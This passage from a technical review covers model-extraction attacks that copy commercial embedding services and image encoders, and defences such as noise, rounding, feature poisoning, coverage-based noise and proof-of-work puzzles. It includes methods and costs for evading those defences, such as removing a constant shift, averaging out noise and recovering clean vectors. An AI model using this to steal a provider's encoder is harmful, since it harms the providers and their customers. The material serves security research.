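An attacker can also train one surrogate on several services. Tamber and colleagues joined Cohere's 1,024-number embeddings and OpenAI's 3,072-number embeddings into single vectors of 4,096 numbers. Because each half has length 1, the cosine similarity of two joined vectors is the average of the two services' similarities. Searching with the joined vectors scored 59.6 on the seven test sets from the table above, better than Cohere's 58.4 or OpenAI's 57.3.

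A single copy trained on the joined vectors scored 54.0, one point more than the copy of Cohere alone, for an extra $88 in embeddings. In the paper's table, it beat the copy of OpenAI alone by 2.2 points, but four of the seven scores behind that copy's 51.8 average are identical to the paper's results for embedding queries only. Using the results for embedding both queries and documents lowers the average to 50.6 and widens the gap to 3.4 points. The combined copy still scored lower than either service.

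*Jasper and Stella (2024)* takes the idea further with a two-billion-parameter student that learned from several large embedding models. The student averaged 71.54 over the 56 datasets of the MTEB benchmark, comparable to models with seven billion parameters. Combining teachers is an established way to build good encoders as well as a way to copy them.

### Did BERT make Cohere's model easier to copy?

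The copy of Cohere's model trained on 100,000 texts scored 50.0 in the smaller test, almost as high as the copy of OpenAI's model trained on 8.7 million. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder started from a version of BERT, as their surrogates did. Cohere had published its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with settings that identified it as a BERT tokenizer. The embedding length of 1,024 also matches BERT large. OpenAI's model is unlikely to have started from BERT because it has longer inputs and vectors.

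Based on this, they recommend that providers start from a model attackers can't guess and avoid publishing details that reveal it. But they didn't test whether a shared starting point makes copying easier, and the two services differ in other ways that could explain the results.

One possible explanation for the gap between the two copies is the length of the vectors. A linear layer that takes 768 numbers can reach only a 768-dimensional slice of OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional space, but it can cover most of Cohere's 1,024 dimensions. A copy limited in this way could still work well when it embeds both queries and documents, but its query vectors would fit poorly with an index built by OpenAI's model. The scores follow this pattern. In the 2024 results, OpenAI's copy trailed Cohere's by 6.3 points when the copies embedded only queries and by 2.0 when they embedded both queries and documents.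 In the published version, the second gap shrank to 0.4. However, OpenAI's vectors stay useful when cut to 256 numbers, so a 768-dimensional slice might hold most of the useful information.

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on starting points, although it covers copies of classifiers and question-answering models rather than encoders. This table gives the copies' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

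| Accuracy (%) | Copy starts from BERT base | Copy starts from BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| Target started from BERT base | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| Target started from BERT large | 72.5 | 77.8 |

Each surrogate copied a target better when both started from the same model. But BERT large was the better starting point for a surrogate even when the target was built on BERT base. Krishna and colleagues also copied a question-answering model built on BERT large. A surrogate that started from XLNet, a stronger language model of a different design, scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for one that started from BERT large. The researchers conclude that matching the target's architecture is "a secondary concern" and that attackers gain more from a powerful starting model.

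If that holds for encoders, hiding the starting model would protect a provider only slightly. Attackers in 2026 can choose from open language models far stronger than BERT. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a newer language model might make a better surrogate, especially for a service built on one. Researchers could test this directly at little expense by taking two open encoders with vectors of the same length, one based on BERT and one not, and copying each with both kinds of surrogate.

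Keeping an encoder's identity secret may be difficult in any case. *The TellTail of Embeddings (2026)* describes queries that retrieve a distinctive pattern of results under one encoder but not under others. When a search system showed its full rankings, this method identified the encoder every time. But it picks from a list of known candidates, so it would more readily reveal which embedding service a company uses than which language model the service's provider started from.

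### Adapters for newer services

Much of the recent work on matching a provider's vectors comes from engineers who want to change encoders without re-embedding every stored document, as they would normally have to. An attacker could use the same methods to search an existing index without paying for the API.

The simplest method is to leave a ready-made encoder unchanged and train a small adapter network to translate its vectors into the target's space. *Transform Before You Query (2025)* proposes this for privacy, so that users can search a company's database without sending it the text of their queries. *HARNESS-LM (2026)*, a paper on matching search queries to advertisements, trains the query encoder itself instead. It used a distance loss to train the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open Qwen3 encoder to search an index built by the 4-billion-parameter version, and the smaller encoder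 recovered the larger one's quality. Both came from the same family, which may have helped.

*ERA* (Chivukula, Wang and Yoon, 2026) reports the test closest to a current commercial service. The three Google researchers trained adapters that let other encoders search an index built with gemini-embedding-001, which Google still sells. Training an adapter starts from 4,000 documents and takes under ten minutes on Google's own AI chips. At $0.15 per million tokens, embedding 4,000 documents of 300 tokens each costs 18 cents, or nothing if the attacker already has the index.

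With so few examples, an adapter can reduce its average error by squeezing all its outputs into a narrow cone, where a search engine can hardly tell them apart. Chivukula and colleagues add a term to the cosine loss that pushes the adapter's outputs $\hat{z}_i$ for different texts towards right angles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spread}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(\frac{\hat{z}_i \cdot \hat{z}_j}{\lVert\hat{z}_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat{z}_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

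Here *B* is the number of texts in a batch. The results below are for an adapter from text-embedding-004, an older Google model, after further training on queries from three of the five collections. Agreement is nDCG@10 with Gemini's top ten results as the right answers, so 100 would mean an identical ranking.

| Measure and loss | ArguAna | FiQA | NFCorpus | SciDocs | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
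| Agreement, distance loss | 66.4 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 76.4 |
| Agreement, cosine and spread | 74.2 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 77.1 |
| Search quality, distance loss | 34.0 | 42.4 | 23.0 | 15.9 | 86.4 |
| Search quality, cosine and spread | 45.9 | 47.5 | 24.3 | 16.4 | 86.5 |

The spread term helped most on ArguAna and FiQA and made little difference elsewhere. Like the negative pairs in a contrastive loss, it pushes vectors apart, so doing this can help with text, at least when there are few examples and the encoder stays fixed. Vujanic and Rückstieß did not need such a term, but they had millions of texts and trained the whole student model.

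With an agreement of 53 to 77, the copy is far from interchangeable with the original. Chivukula and colleagues partly compensate with a second small network that predicts which queries the adapter will handle badly and sends them to Gemini. When the target was to send a fifth of queries to Gemini, the average response time fell from about 160 milliseconds to between 38 and 86. An attacker could do the same, paying for the hardest queries and answering the rest with the copy.

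## Why noise, rounding and truncation do not protect embeddings

A provider could try to hinder these attacks by returning slightly less accurate vectors, for instance by adding random noise or dropping digits, so that the attacker trains its surrogate on damaged examples. But the attacker looks like any other customer, so honest customers must search or classify with the same damaged vectors. A static change, one that the API applies to everybody, helps only if it harms the attacker's training more than the customers' work, which it did not do in most tests.

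The attacker also has an advantage over customers, who get a damaged vector for every new input. The attacker needs the API only to train a surrogate, and can then compute as many undamaged vectors as it likes.

### Averaging out random noise

Suppose the API adds random noise $\eta_i$ to each vector, so that the attacker stores $y_i = f_t(x_i) + \eta_i$ for image $x_i$. Suppose also that *m* of the images are so alike that the surrogate gives them all roughly the same vector, *v*. The squared-error loss on those images is:

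$$L(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert v - y_i \rVert^2$$

Its gradient, $2\sum_i (v - y_i)$, is zero when *v* is the average of the stored vectors:

$$v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(x_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta_i$$

The surrogate therefore learns the average of the clean vectors plus the average of the noise. If the noise is independent for each image, with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, its average over *m* similar images has a standard deviation of only *σ*/√*m*. Averaging over 100 similar images cuts the standard deviation to a tenth.

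This assumes that the surrogate doesn't memorise the noise on each image, which a large network might do with a small query set. An attacker can also average out noise before training. The RDA attack, which stores the mean embedding of ten views of each image, would cut independent noise to less than a third of its original level.

Sha and colleagues tested Gaussian noise on a CIFAR10 encoder, using STL10 both for the queries and as the downstream task. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 cut the target's accuracy from 0.734 to 0.098, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The Cont-Steal copy's accuracy fell from 0.729 to 0.410, which is poor but still four times the accuracy of the noisy target.

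Dziedzic and colleagues tried noise with a mean of 0 and with a mean of 10. Their attacker made 9,000 queries and trained with squared error. Their customer trained a small two-layer classifier on the noisy vectors. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10.

| Standard deviation | Customer (%), mean 0 | Copy (%), mean 0 | Customer (%), mean 10 | Copy (%), mean 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
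| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

With zero-mean noise, the copy and the customer scored within a point of each other. With a mean of 10, the copy lost more than nine points at a standard deviation of 1 and hardly changed as the standard deviation rose to 4. The constant shift must have caused the loss, not the randomness. This fits the derivation, since averaging does not remove the mean of the noise.

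An attacker can easily undo a constant shift by subtracting the average of all its stored vectors from each one before training. This also removes the average of the original, unshifted vectors, but a linear probe can make up for that with its bias term. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only an attacker that didn't adapt to the defence. The shift could also harm customers who search by cosine similarity, because adding a large constant to every entry makes all the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

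Noise can work better if the API doesn't apply it equally to all customers. In another test, Dziedzic and colleagues replaced a vector with very large noise only if it closely resembled one that the API had already returned to the same customer. Accuracy fell from 53.1% to 41.2% for an attacker that sent two altered versions of each image, but only from 66.9% to 65.4% for the honest customer. An attacker that sends each image once, as StolenEncoder does, would mostly avoid this noise. B4B applies the idea more broadly, adding more noise as a customer's queries cover more of the embedding space.

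### Rounding and keeping only the largest entries

Rounding to one decimal changes each entry by at most 0.05. If all errors between −0.05 and 0.05 are equally likely, their standard deviation is 0.1/√12, or about 0.029. For a 512-entry embedding, the error vector then has a length of about 0.029 × √512, or 0.65.

Rounding is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same error, but the errors can still cancel across similar images. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 for four similar photographs. Rounding to one decimal place turns these into 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Every value is wrong, but the average is still 0.05.

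In top-*k* truncation, the API keeps the *k* entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, for example, (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0).

Liu and colleagues tested both defences against StolenEncoder, with the classification of GTSRB traffic signs as the downstream task. The target column gives the accuracy of a classifier that a customer trains and tests on the altered vectors. Each encoder is named after the set of images used to train it.

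| Accuracy (%) | STL10 encoder: target | Copy | CIFAR10 encoder: target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 entries, unrounded | 74.97 | 74.57 | 80.67 | 79.43 |
| Two decimals | 74.62 | 75.69 | 80.50 | 79.08 |
| One decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 | 72.87 | 77.05 |
| 100 largest entries | 72.85 | 74.87 | 78.07 | 78.66 |
| 50 largest entries | 67.93 | 72.68 | 72.57 | 74.48 |
| 10 largest entries | 48.67 | 63.44 | 56.59 | 61.39 |
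| Largest entry only | 18.59 | 17.58 | 26.28 | 21.06 |

Liu and colleagues' figures show that the target is sensitive to rounding and the copy is not, although they conclude that neither is. Rounding to one decimal lowered accuracy by almost nine points for customers of the STL10 encoder, but did not reduce the accuracy of the attacker's copy.

Truncation lowered the copies' accuracy, but it usually lowered the accuracy customers got by more. With 50 entries left in each embedding, customers of the STL10 encoder got 67.93%. A SimCLR encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on just 2,500 photographs scored 71.40% on the same task, so customers could have done better without the service. The copy fell behind the target only when very few entries were left. Sha and colleagues found that truncation weakened Cont-Steal more than their other perturbations did, but it also greatly reduced the target's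 performance.

The one-decimal result doesn't apply to services that return vectors of length 1, including OpenAI's. A vector of length 1 with 3,072 entries has a typical entry of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and any entry between −0.05 and 0.05 rounds to zero. If the entries follow a bell curve, only about 17 stay nonzero. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) give the same reason for not using coarse fixed formats in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, a study of compressed text embeddings. They set the rounding levels so that each level covers an equal share of the entries. A provider that wanted to round text embeddings would need to do something similar or it would lose customers.

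### Poisoning the attacker's training

Random noise wastes much of its effect, since it doesn't push the surrogate in any particular direction. Feature poisoning instead looks for the most harmful change of a given size. Liu and colleagues' version finds a change *δ* for each query that makes the attacker's loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\left(f_t(x) + \delta,\, f_s'(x)\right) + \lambda\, d\left(f_t(x) + \delta,\, f_s'(A(x))\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

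This is StolenEncoder's loss for one image, where $A(x)$ is an altered version of the image. The provider can't see the attacker's surrogate, so it trains a stand-in, $f_s'$. The bound *ε* limits either the total length of the change (an L2 bound) or the change to any single entry (an L∞ bound).

| Accuracy (%) | STL10 encoder: target | Copy | Food101 encoder: target | Copy | CIFAR10 encoder: target | Copy |
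|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 74.97 | 74.57 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 80.67 | 79.43 |
| L2 bound 1 | 73.37 | 75.19 | 78.13 | 75.07 | 80.73 | 74.14 |
| L2 bound 3 | 73.59 | 73.70 | 74.11 | 72.79 | 82.43 | 71.12 |
| L2 bound 5 | 67.51 | 71.19 | 73.49 | 71.70 | 80.44 | 72.85 |
| L2 bound 10 | 48.28 | 53.41 | 48.14 | 51.68 | 66.91 | 57.56 |
| L∞ bound 0.05 | 60.26 | 56.73 | 64.43 | 58.24 | 70.75 | 56.52 |
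| L∞ bound 0.1 | 49.60 | 42.65 | 49.49 | 42.07 | 56.92 | 40.27 |

Liu and colleagues write that poisoning harms the copy by harming the target, which fits the STL10 and Food101 encoders but not the CIFAR10 encoder. On CIFAR10, an L2 bound of 3 cut the copy's accuracy by eight points while the customers' accuracy rose slightly. The copy's 71.12% was no better than the 71.40% that SimCLR reached without the API, so the defence removed the whole benefit of the attack in this one setting.

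However, these tests favored the provider. Liu and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong defender that knew the attacker's distance measure, value of *λ* and image alterations, and trained the stand-in with the same settings. A real provider would have to guess these settings. The attacker also did nothing to counter the poisoning.

The kind of bound also mattered. Customers of the STL10 encoder lost 25 points under an L∞ bound of 0.1 but 1.4 points under an L2 bound of 3, even though the L∞ bound allows a smaller L2 change of at most 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3. This is probably because the most harmful change under an L∞ bound moves nearly every entry by the full 0.1, which is large compared with the small entries.

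Feature poisoning ignores the customers and simply hopes that a small *ε* will spare them. Prediction poisoning, a defence for classifiers, tries to protect them explicitly. Dziedzic and colleagues worked out what it would require for an encoder. If the attacker trains with squared error, the true vector *y* and the altered vector $\tilde{y}$ move its parameters in these directions:

$$a = -\frac{2}{n} J^{T}\left(f_s(x) - y\right), \qquad b = -\frac{2}{n} J^{T}\left(f_s(x) - \tilde{y}\right)$$

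Here *n* is the length of the vector, and the matrix *J* records how each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each of its parameters. The provider should choose $\tilde{y}$ to make *a* and *b* as different as possible. It can estimate *J* from a stand-in, as before. But it also has to keep the customer's training on course. If the customer trains a classifier *G* with parameters *φ*, the directions for the true and altered vectors are:

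$$c = \sum_{i} t_i\, \nabla_{\varphi} \log G(y)_i, \qquad d = \sum_{i} t_i\, \nabla_{\varphi} \log G(\tilde{y})_i$$

These two should be as similar as possible, but they depend on *t*, the correct label for the customer's task, and customers of an embedding service send inputs without labels. A classifier's provider knows which classes its customers are predicting. An encoder's provider might have one customer sorting photographs by species and another sorting them by background, and a change that is harmless to one could ruin the other's results. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest optimising for several possible tasks at once, or making each customer declare a task in advance. Optimising for several tasks reduces how much the defence can hinder the attacker, while requiring a declared task removes much of the benefit of selling a general-purpose encoder.

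### Recovering the clean vectors

Attackers can also try to repair the vectors before training on them. BESA, by Ren and colleagues, uses one set of networks to recognise which defence the provider has applied and another to estimate the original vector. The attacker trains both sets on vectors from its own encoders, because it has the clean and damaged versions of those. The first set identified the defence correctly more than 98% of the time on simple datasets such as MNIST and slightly less often on harder ones.

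The table gives the accuracy of StolenEncoder's copies without and with recovery. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Top-*k* (%) | Rounding (%) | Gaussian noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 63.6 → 76.1 | 64.6 → 77.2 | 62.3 → 78.6 |
| SVHN | 61.2 → 69.3 | 60.9 → 70.1 | 62.5 → 68.8 |
| ImageNette | 69.4 → 74.3 | 67.2 → 72.1 | 68.1 → 75.7 |

The largest gain was on the easier MNIST digits, where recovery raised a basic attack's result from 71.24% to 95.87% against combined rounding and noise. Preparing the networks took four to nine hours per dataset, and an attacker could reuse them against other encoders.

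Recovery also helped against defences the attacker hadn't prepared for. When the recovery networks were trained only on rounding and noise, they raised the basic attack's accuracy on MNIST under top-*k* from 57.43% to 64.47%. This result is hard to compare with the earlier ones, because the same attack without recovery scored 79.65% against top-*k* in the main experiment. How the recovery networks were trained shouldn't affect an attack that doesn't use them, so something else must have differed between the two experiments.

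The gains from undoing rounding are also odd, because Liu and colleagues found that rounding hardly hurt the copies, so there should have been little to recover. Ren and colleagues may have rounded more coarsely, or the recovery networks may have passed on something useful from the attacker's own encoders. Their results tables omit the copies' accuracy with no defence, so they don't show which explanation is right. The tables also omit the target's accuracy under each defence, so a reader can't tell whether the service was still worth buying.

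Ren and colleagues assume that these defences work against ordinary attacks. They cite Liu and colleagues' test on the Food101 encoder, where a defence with an L∞ bound of 0.1 reduced the copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The same defence reduced the target's accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%, which would make the encoder much less useful to the provider's customers.

### The compressed embeddings that providers already sell

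Providers already offer embeddings with rounded entries or fewer dimensions, because these are cheaper to store and search. An int8 embedding stores each entry as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit number, and a binary embedding keeps one bit per entry, usually its sign. How well these embeddings work shows how much information a provider could withhold before customers noticed.

Compressed embeddings still work well. *Cohere int8 & binary Embeddings* (Reimers, 2024) reports that Cohere's int8 embeddings keep 99.99% of the original search quality and its binary ones 90–98%. Cohere had trained the model to cope with compression. *Introducing voyage-3.5 and voyage-3.5-lite* (MongoDB, 2025) reports that voyage-3.5 beats OpenAI's large model by 8.26% with full-precision vectors and by 8.25% with int8. Binary vectors of half the length still beat OpenAI's full-precision vectors by 3.63%. Jina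 AI describes its encoders as well suited to binary vectors, but using them cuts the nDCG@10 of its older English model from 47.13 to 42.05, a loss of about 11%.

Those figures come from the companies themselves, but an outside test found broadly similar results. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers*, Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026) compressed the vectors of six encoders, including Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They tested five encoders on collections of up to 2.68 million passages and measured how much relevant material appeared in the first five results. With four bits per entry, all five kept at least 97% of their full-precision score. With three bits, they kept between 92% and just over 98% on the largest collection.

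Two bits were too few, especially for large collections. The loss was 1–4% with 10,000 passages but 10–23% with 2.68 million, because a bigger index contains more close matches that can outrank the right answer. A provider that compressed its vectors this far to deter attackers would most harm the customers with the most documents, who probably also pay it the most.

Heavy compression also degrades search much more than classification. Kisako and colleagues compressed the vectors of gte-Qwen2, an open text encoder, by shortening and rounding them. At 0.01% of their original size, or about 11 bits per text, the vectors kept 99.5% of the encoder's classification score but only 5.9% of its search score. At 1%, they kept 96.0% of its search score. Compression severe enough to make the vectors useless to an attacker for classification would therefore make the service useless for search.

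These tests measure how much compression customers can tolerate, not how well a surrogate would learn from compressed vectors. A binary vector keeps only the sign of each entry, but if the entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, its cosine similarity to the original is still about 0.80. The errors may also partly cancel across similar texts, as they do with rounding, because an entry near zero will be positive for some texts and negative for others. For now, an attacker can avoid these errors by requesting full-precision vectors. To use compression as a defence, a provider would have to withhold full-precision vectors from every customer.

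## Penalising customers who cover too much of the embedding space

If a provider knew which accounts were copying its encoder, it could degrade only those accounts' vectors and spare honest customers. But customers rarely say what they want the embeddings for, so the provider has to judge them by their queries.

### Near-duplicate queries

Cont-Steal and RDA leave an obvious trace because they send several altered versions of each image, which most customers have no reason to do. Dziedzic and colleagues built a detector to spot pairs of altered versions of the same image by comparing the projection head's outputs. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more of these pairs but also raises more false alarms.

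| Cosine similarity that triggers a flag | Altered pairs missed (%) | Unrelated images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9.4 | 31.4 |
| 0.50 | 21.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.55 | 34.1 | 7.0 |

The detector missed 49.0% of altered pairs and flagged 7.7% of unrelated images when it ran without the head and used distance instead of cosine similarity. None of these error rates would suit a paid service, and honest customers who embed video frames also send near-duplicates.

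PRADA, an older detector designed for classifiers, also uses the distances between a customer's queries. It is based on the assumption that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested it on text queries like those sent to language models. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

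### Counting the buckets a customer has filled

In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) proposed tracking how much of the embedding space each account's vectors cover, and adding more noise as that share grows. A customer who classifies house numbers receives vectors from one small region of the space, whereas someone who wants to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from all over it.

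To measure the share, B4B uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to land together. The method is random projection. In its usual form, the provider draws 12 random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector falls on. That gives 12 bits, and so 2¹² = 4,096 possible buckets. If the angle between two vectors is *θ* degrees, a random plane separates them with probability *θ*/180, so the chance that they share a bucket is:

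$$P(\text{same bucket}) = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{12}$$

In the toy example, the cat and kitten sentences are 16° apart and share a bucket about 32% of the time. The cat and central bank sentences are 80° apart and share a bucket less than 0.1% of the time.

An account's coverage is the fraction of the 4,096 buckets that contain at least one of its vectors. The provider stores only one bit per bucket, or 512 bytes per account. Comparing every pair of vectors would measure spread more directly, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of queries.

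The share of buckets that a user's queries fill depends on how many buckets there are. With 2⁸ buckets, ImageNet photographs filled all of them after about 50,000 queries. With 2¹⁴, they never filled more than 40%. With 2¹², they filled about 80% after 100,000 queries, whereas Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10 each filled less than 30% after 50,000. The tests used a public ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam.

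### Turning coverage into noise

B4B adds Gaussian noise to each returned vector. If *c* is the account's coverage, the noise has this standard deviation:

$$\sigma(c) = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

The provider chooses the coverage level *β* that it considers excessive and the noise *α* to add at that level. The small number *λ* keeps the curve flat near zero. In the main experiments *λ* = 10⁻⁶, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, so ln(*α*/*λ*) is 13.8. At 50% coverage the exponent is 13.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 8.6, and the noise is about 5,600 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.006. At 30% the noise is 0.0002, and at 80% it is 1. It grows tenfold with every additional 13 percentage points of coverage.

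These settings depend on the encoder. For DINO, another self-supervised image encoder, Dubiński and colleagues had to raise *α* to 1,000 because its vectors were about a thousand times longer. A service that returns vectors of length 1 would need a much smaller *α* because their entries are tiny.

### Results against a single account

The table shows linear-probe accuracy for customers and for copies made from one account. The attackers trained with InfoNCE. LAION is a very large collection of web images.

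| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, no defence | 90.4 | 75.5 | 91.2 |
| Customer, B4B | 90.2 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, no defence | 65.2 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 50,000 ImageNet queries, B4B | 35.7 | 19.7 | 70.0 |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, no defence | 68.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 100,000 ImageNet queries, B4B | 12.0 | 20.0 | 69.6 |
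| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, no defence | 64.9 | 59.0 | 84.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 LAION queries, B4B | 41.0 | 34.4 | 72.9 |

Under B4B, customers lost less than a percentage point of accuracy, while the copy made with 100,000 ImageNet queries fell from 68.1% to 12.0% on CIFAR10, where random guessing scores 10%. No static defence separated customers from attackers this well. The copy made with LAION queries did much better than the ImageNet copy, even though both datasets cover a large part of the embedding space. The steep cost function may explain this, because it turns a small difference in coverage into a large difference in noise.

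A stricter setting can hurt customers. With *β* = 0.3, their accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 90.4% to 88.1%. Lowering *α* to 0.1 raised it to 90.2% and still limited the copy made with 100,000 queries to 10.4% accuracy.

The 12.0% figure overstates the protection, because a sensible attacker would not have sent all 100,000 queries. The copy made with 50,000 queries scored 35.7%, and the vectors from the other 50,000 were so noisy that adding them made the copy worse. An attacker could detect the noise by resending the same image from time to time and checking whether its vector had changed, and could then stop or discard the later vectors. The best copy under B4B may come from fewer than 50,000 queries, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test smaller single-account attacks.

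Those smaller attacks matter because StolenEncoder used only 2,500 queries against small encoders and 5,000 against Clarifai's service. If *n* random images spread evenly over the buckets, their expected coverage is:

$$c(n) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{4096}\right)^{n}$$

This is also the largest share of buckets that random images can fill on average, because an uneven spread leaves more of them empty. For 2,500 images the share is 46%, and B4B's noise is about 0.003. For 5,000 images it is 70%, and the noise reaches about 0.2 only on the last few vectors. When Dubiński and colleagues added noise of 0.1 to every vector, the copy lost less than a point on CIFAR10. B4B would therefore do little against an attack of this size with the settings in the main experiment.

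The paper's noise levels are also hard to reconcile. Dubiński and colleagues chose *α* = 1 after finding that customers' accuracy fell to that of random guessing at a noise level of about 0.5. But in their comparison with static noise, customers still reached 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 at a noise level of 10. A copy trained on 50,000 of those vectors scored 36.3%, about the same as a copy made under B4B, where the noise should have stayed below 1. The two experiments may have scaled the noise differently. A provider would have to calibrate B4B on its own encoder rather than copy the published settings.

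B4B also gives each account a different version of the embedding space to stop attackers from dividing their queries among several accounts. Xiao and colleagues report that their attack gets past that measure as well as the coverage tracking and the noise.

### Honest customers with broad data

The customers in these experiments each had one narrow task, such as telling ten kinds of clothing apart. Dubiński and colleagues argue that this is typical, because an encoder's training data has to be more varied than any single customer's. They also tried images of 118 dog breeds from ImageNet, which covered more of the embedding space than CIFAR10 but less than all of ImageNet.

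A stock-photo library's pictures might be as varied as those in ImageNet or LAION, the two datasets used to represent the attacker. B4B would then treat the library as an attacker, and the library's search results would get worse as its archive grew.

The problem is probably worse for text, because search companies routinely embed broad collections. The MS MARCO passages that Tamber and colleagues used in their attacks came from web pages that Bing had retrieved. A company building a web search engine could send the same passages, and no measure based only on query content could distinguish that company from an attacker.

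Coverage as B4B defines it also never goes down. A consultancy that embeds medical papers for one client and legal contracts for the next would keep filling new buckets. The provider could clear the record every month, but a patient attacker would benefit too. The provider could instead raise *β* for customers it trusted, but it would then be relying on contracts and identity checks to prevent extraction by those customers.

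### Evidence from text queries

Dubiński and colleagues tested only image encoders. The nearest evidence for text comes from Liu, Guo and Dong's study, which includes CAP, a defence for language models that also uses a coverage score. They used the score only to raise alarms, without CAP's changes to the model's outputs, and detected 21.4% of attackers at a false-alarm rate of 1.9%.

Another test casts doubt on the assumption that copiers cover more of the embedding space. It paired attackers' queries with ordinary queries in 14 combinations and set alarm thresholds from the ordinary queries. A rule that flagged deviations in only one direction caught 28.6% of the batches made up entirely of attackers' queries. A rule that flagged coverage that was either too high or too low caught all of them, but false alarms rose from 6.6% to 12.6%. If the one-sided rule flagged high coverage, most attackers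 must have covered less of the space than ordinary users. That is plausible, since some sent only medical questions and others used a fixed template.

Liu and colleagues got better results by comparing distributions. Their detector embeds a batch of 1,500 incoming queries and a batch of 1,500 past queries from honest users. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two batches, which is large when queries resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. The detector flagged every batch of only attackers' queries and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches. When attackers' queries made up 10% of a batch, it flagged 93.7% of such batches, and at 5% it flagged 59.0%.

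But the honest batches came from the same public dataset as the honest reference queries, so the detector already had examples of similar traffic. Embedding services constantly get new customers with new kinds of data, and this detector might flag many of them. When 5% of the reference queries came from attackers, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. The study tested attacks on classifiers and language models, not on embedding services, and used no real API traffic. Neither paper therefore shows how often coverage tracking would penalise honest customers of a commercial text encoder.

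### Making customers solve puzzles

Noise is a harsh penalty for honest customers who trigger it by mistake, because it makes the embeddings less useful. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence for classifiers that makes suspicious users do extra computation instead. Users must solve a puzzle before the server releases an answer, and the puzzles are harder for users who seem to be extracting more information than normal.

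The puzzle is HashCash, which was designed to stop people from flooding servers with requests and which Bitcoin adapted for mining. A hash function turns any string into a number that looks random. The server sends a challenge string, and the user must find a suffix that makes the hash of the combined string start with *k* zero bits. No shortcut is known, so the user has to try one suffix after another. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the user needs 2ᵏ tries on average. The server can check the answer with a single hash.

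Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. The original software counted zeros in hexadecimal, where one digit is four bits, so each extra zero multiplied the work by 16. In Dziedzic and colleagues' tests, five hexadecimal zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven took up to 511 seconds. They switched to counting bits for finer control.

To set the difficulty, the server uses PATE, a method from privacy research, to estimate how much each answer reveals about the training data. The provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains a classifier, called a teacher, on each. The experiments used 250 teachers for digits and 50 for CIFAR10. The more the teachers agree on a class, the less the answer depends on any one training example, and the less it is estimated to reveal. The server adds up these estimates for each user and compares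 the total with the expected total for an honest user after the same number of queries. The required solving time grows exponentially with the difference.

The table gives results for a CIFAR10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy.

| User | Queries | Query time without puzzles (seconds) | Query time with puzzles (seconds) | Copy's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, CIFAR10 images | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | – |
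| MixMatch attack, CIFAR10 images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7 |
| Knockoff attack, CIFAR100 images | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8 |
| DataFree attack, synthetic images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2 |

The Knockoff attack took 174 times as long with puzzles, while the honest customer waited 23% longer. But the MixMatch attacker, who had images like the provider's and also trained on unlabelled ones, was delayed by only 31 seconds and made the best copy. The defence mainly slows attackers who lack suitable data. Even the Knockoff attacker's delay was 24 hours of computing. That would cost $70 at the $2.93 an hour that Sha and colleagues used for a rented graphics card, and much less on an ordinary processor.

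### Puzzles for an embedding service

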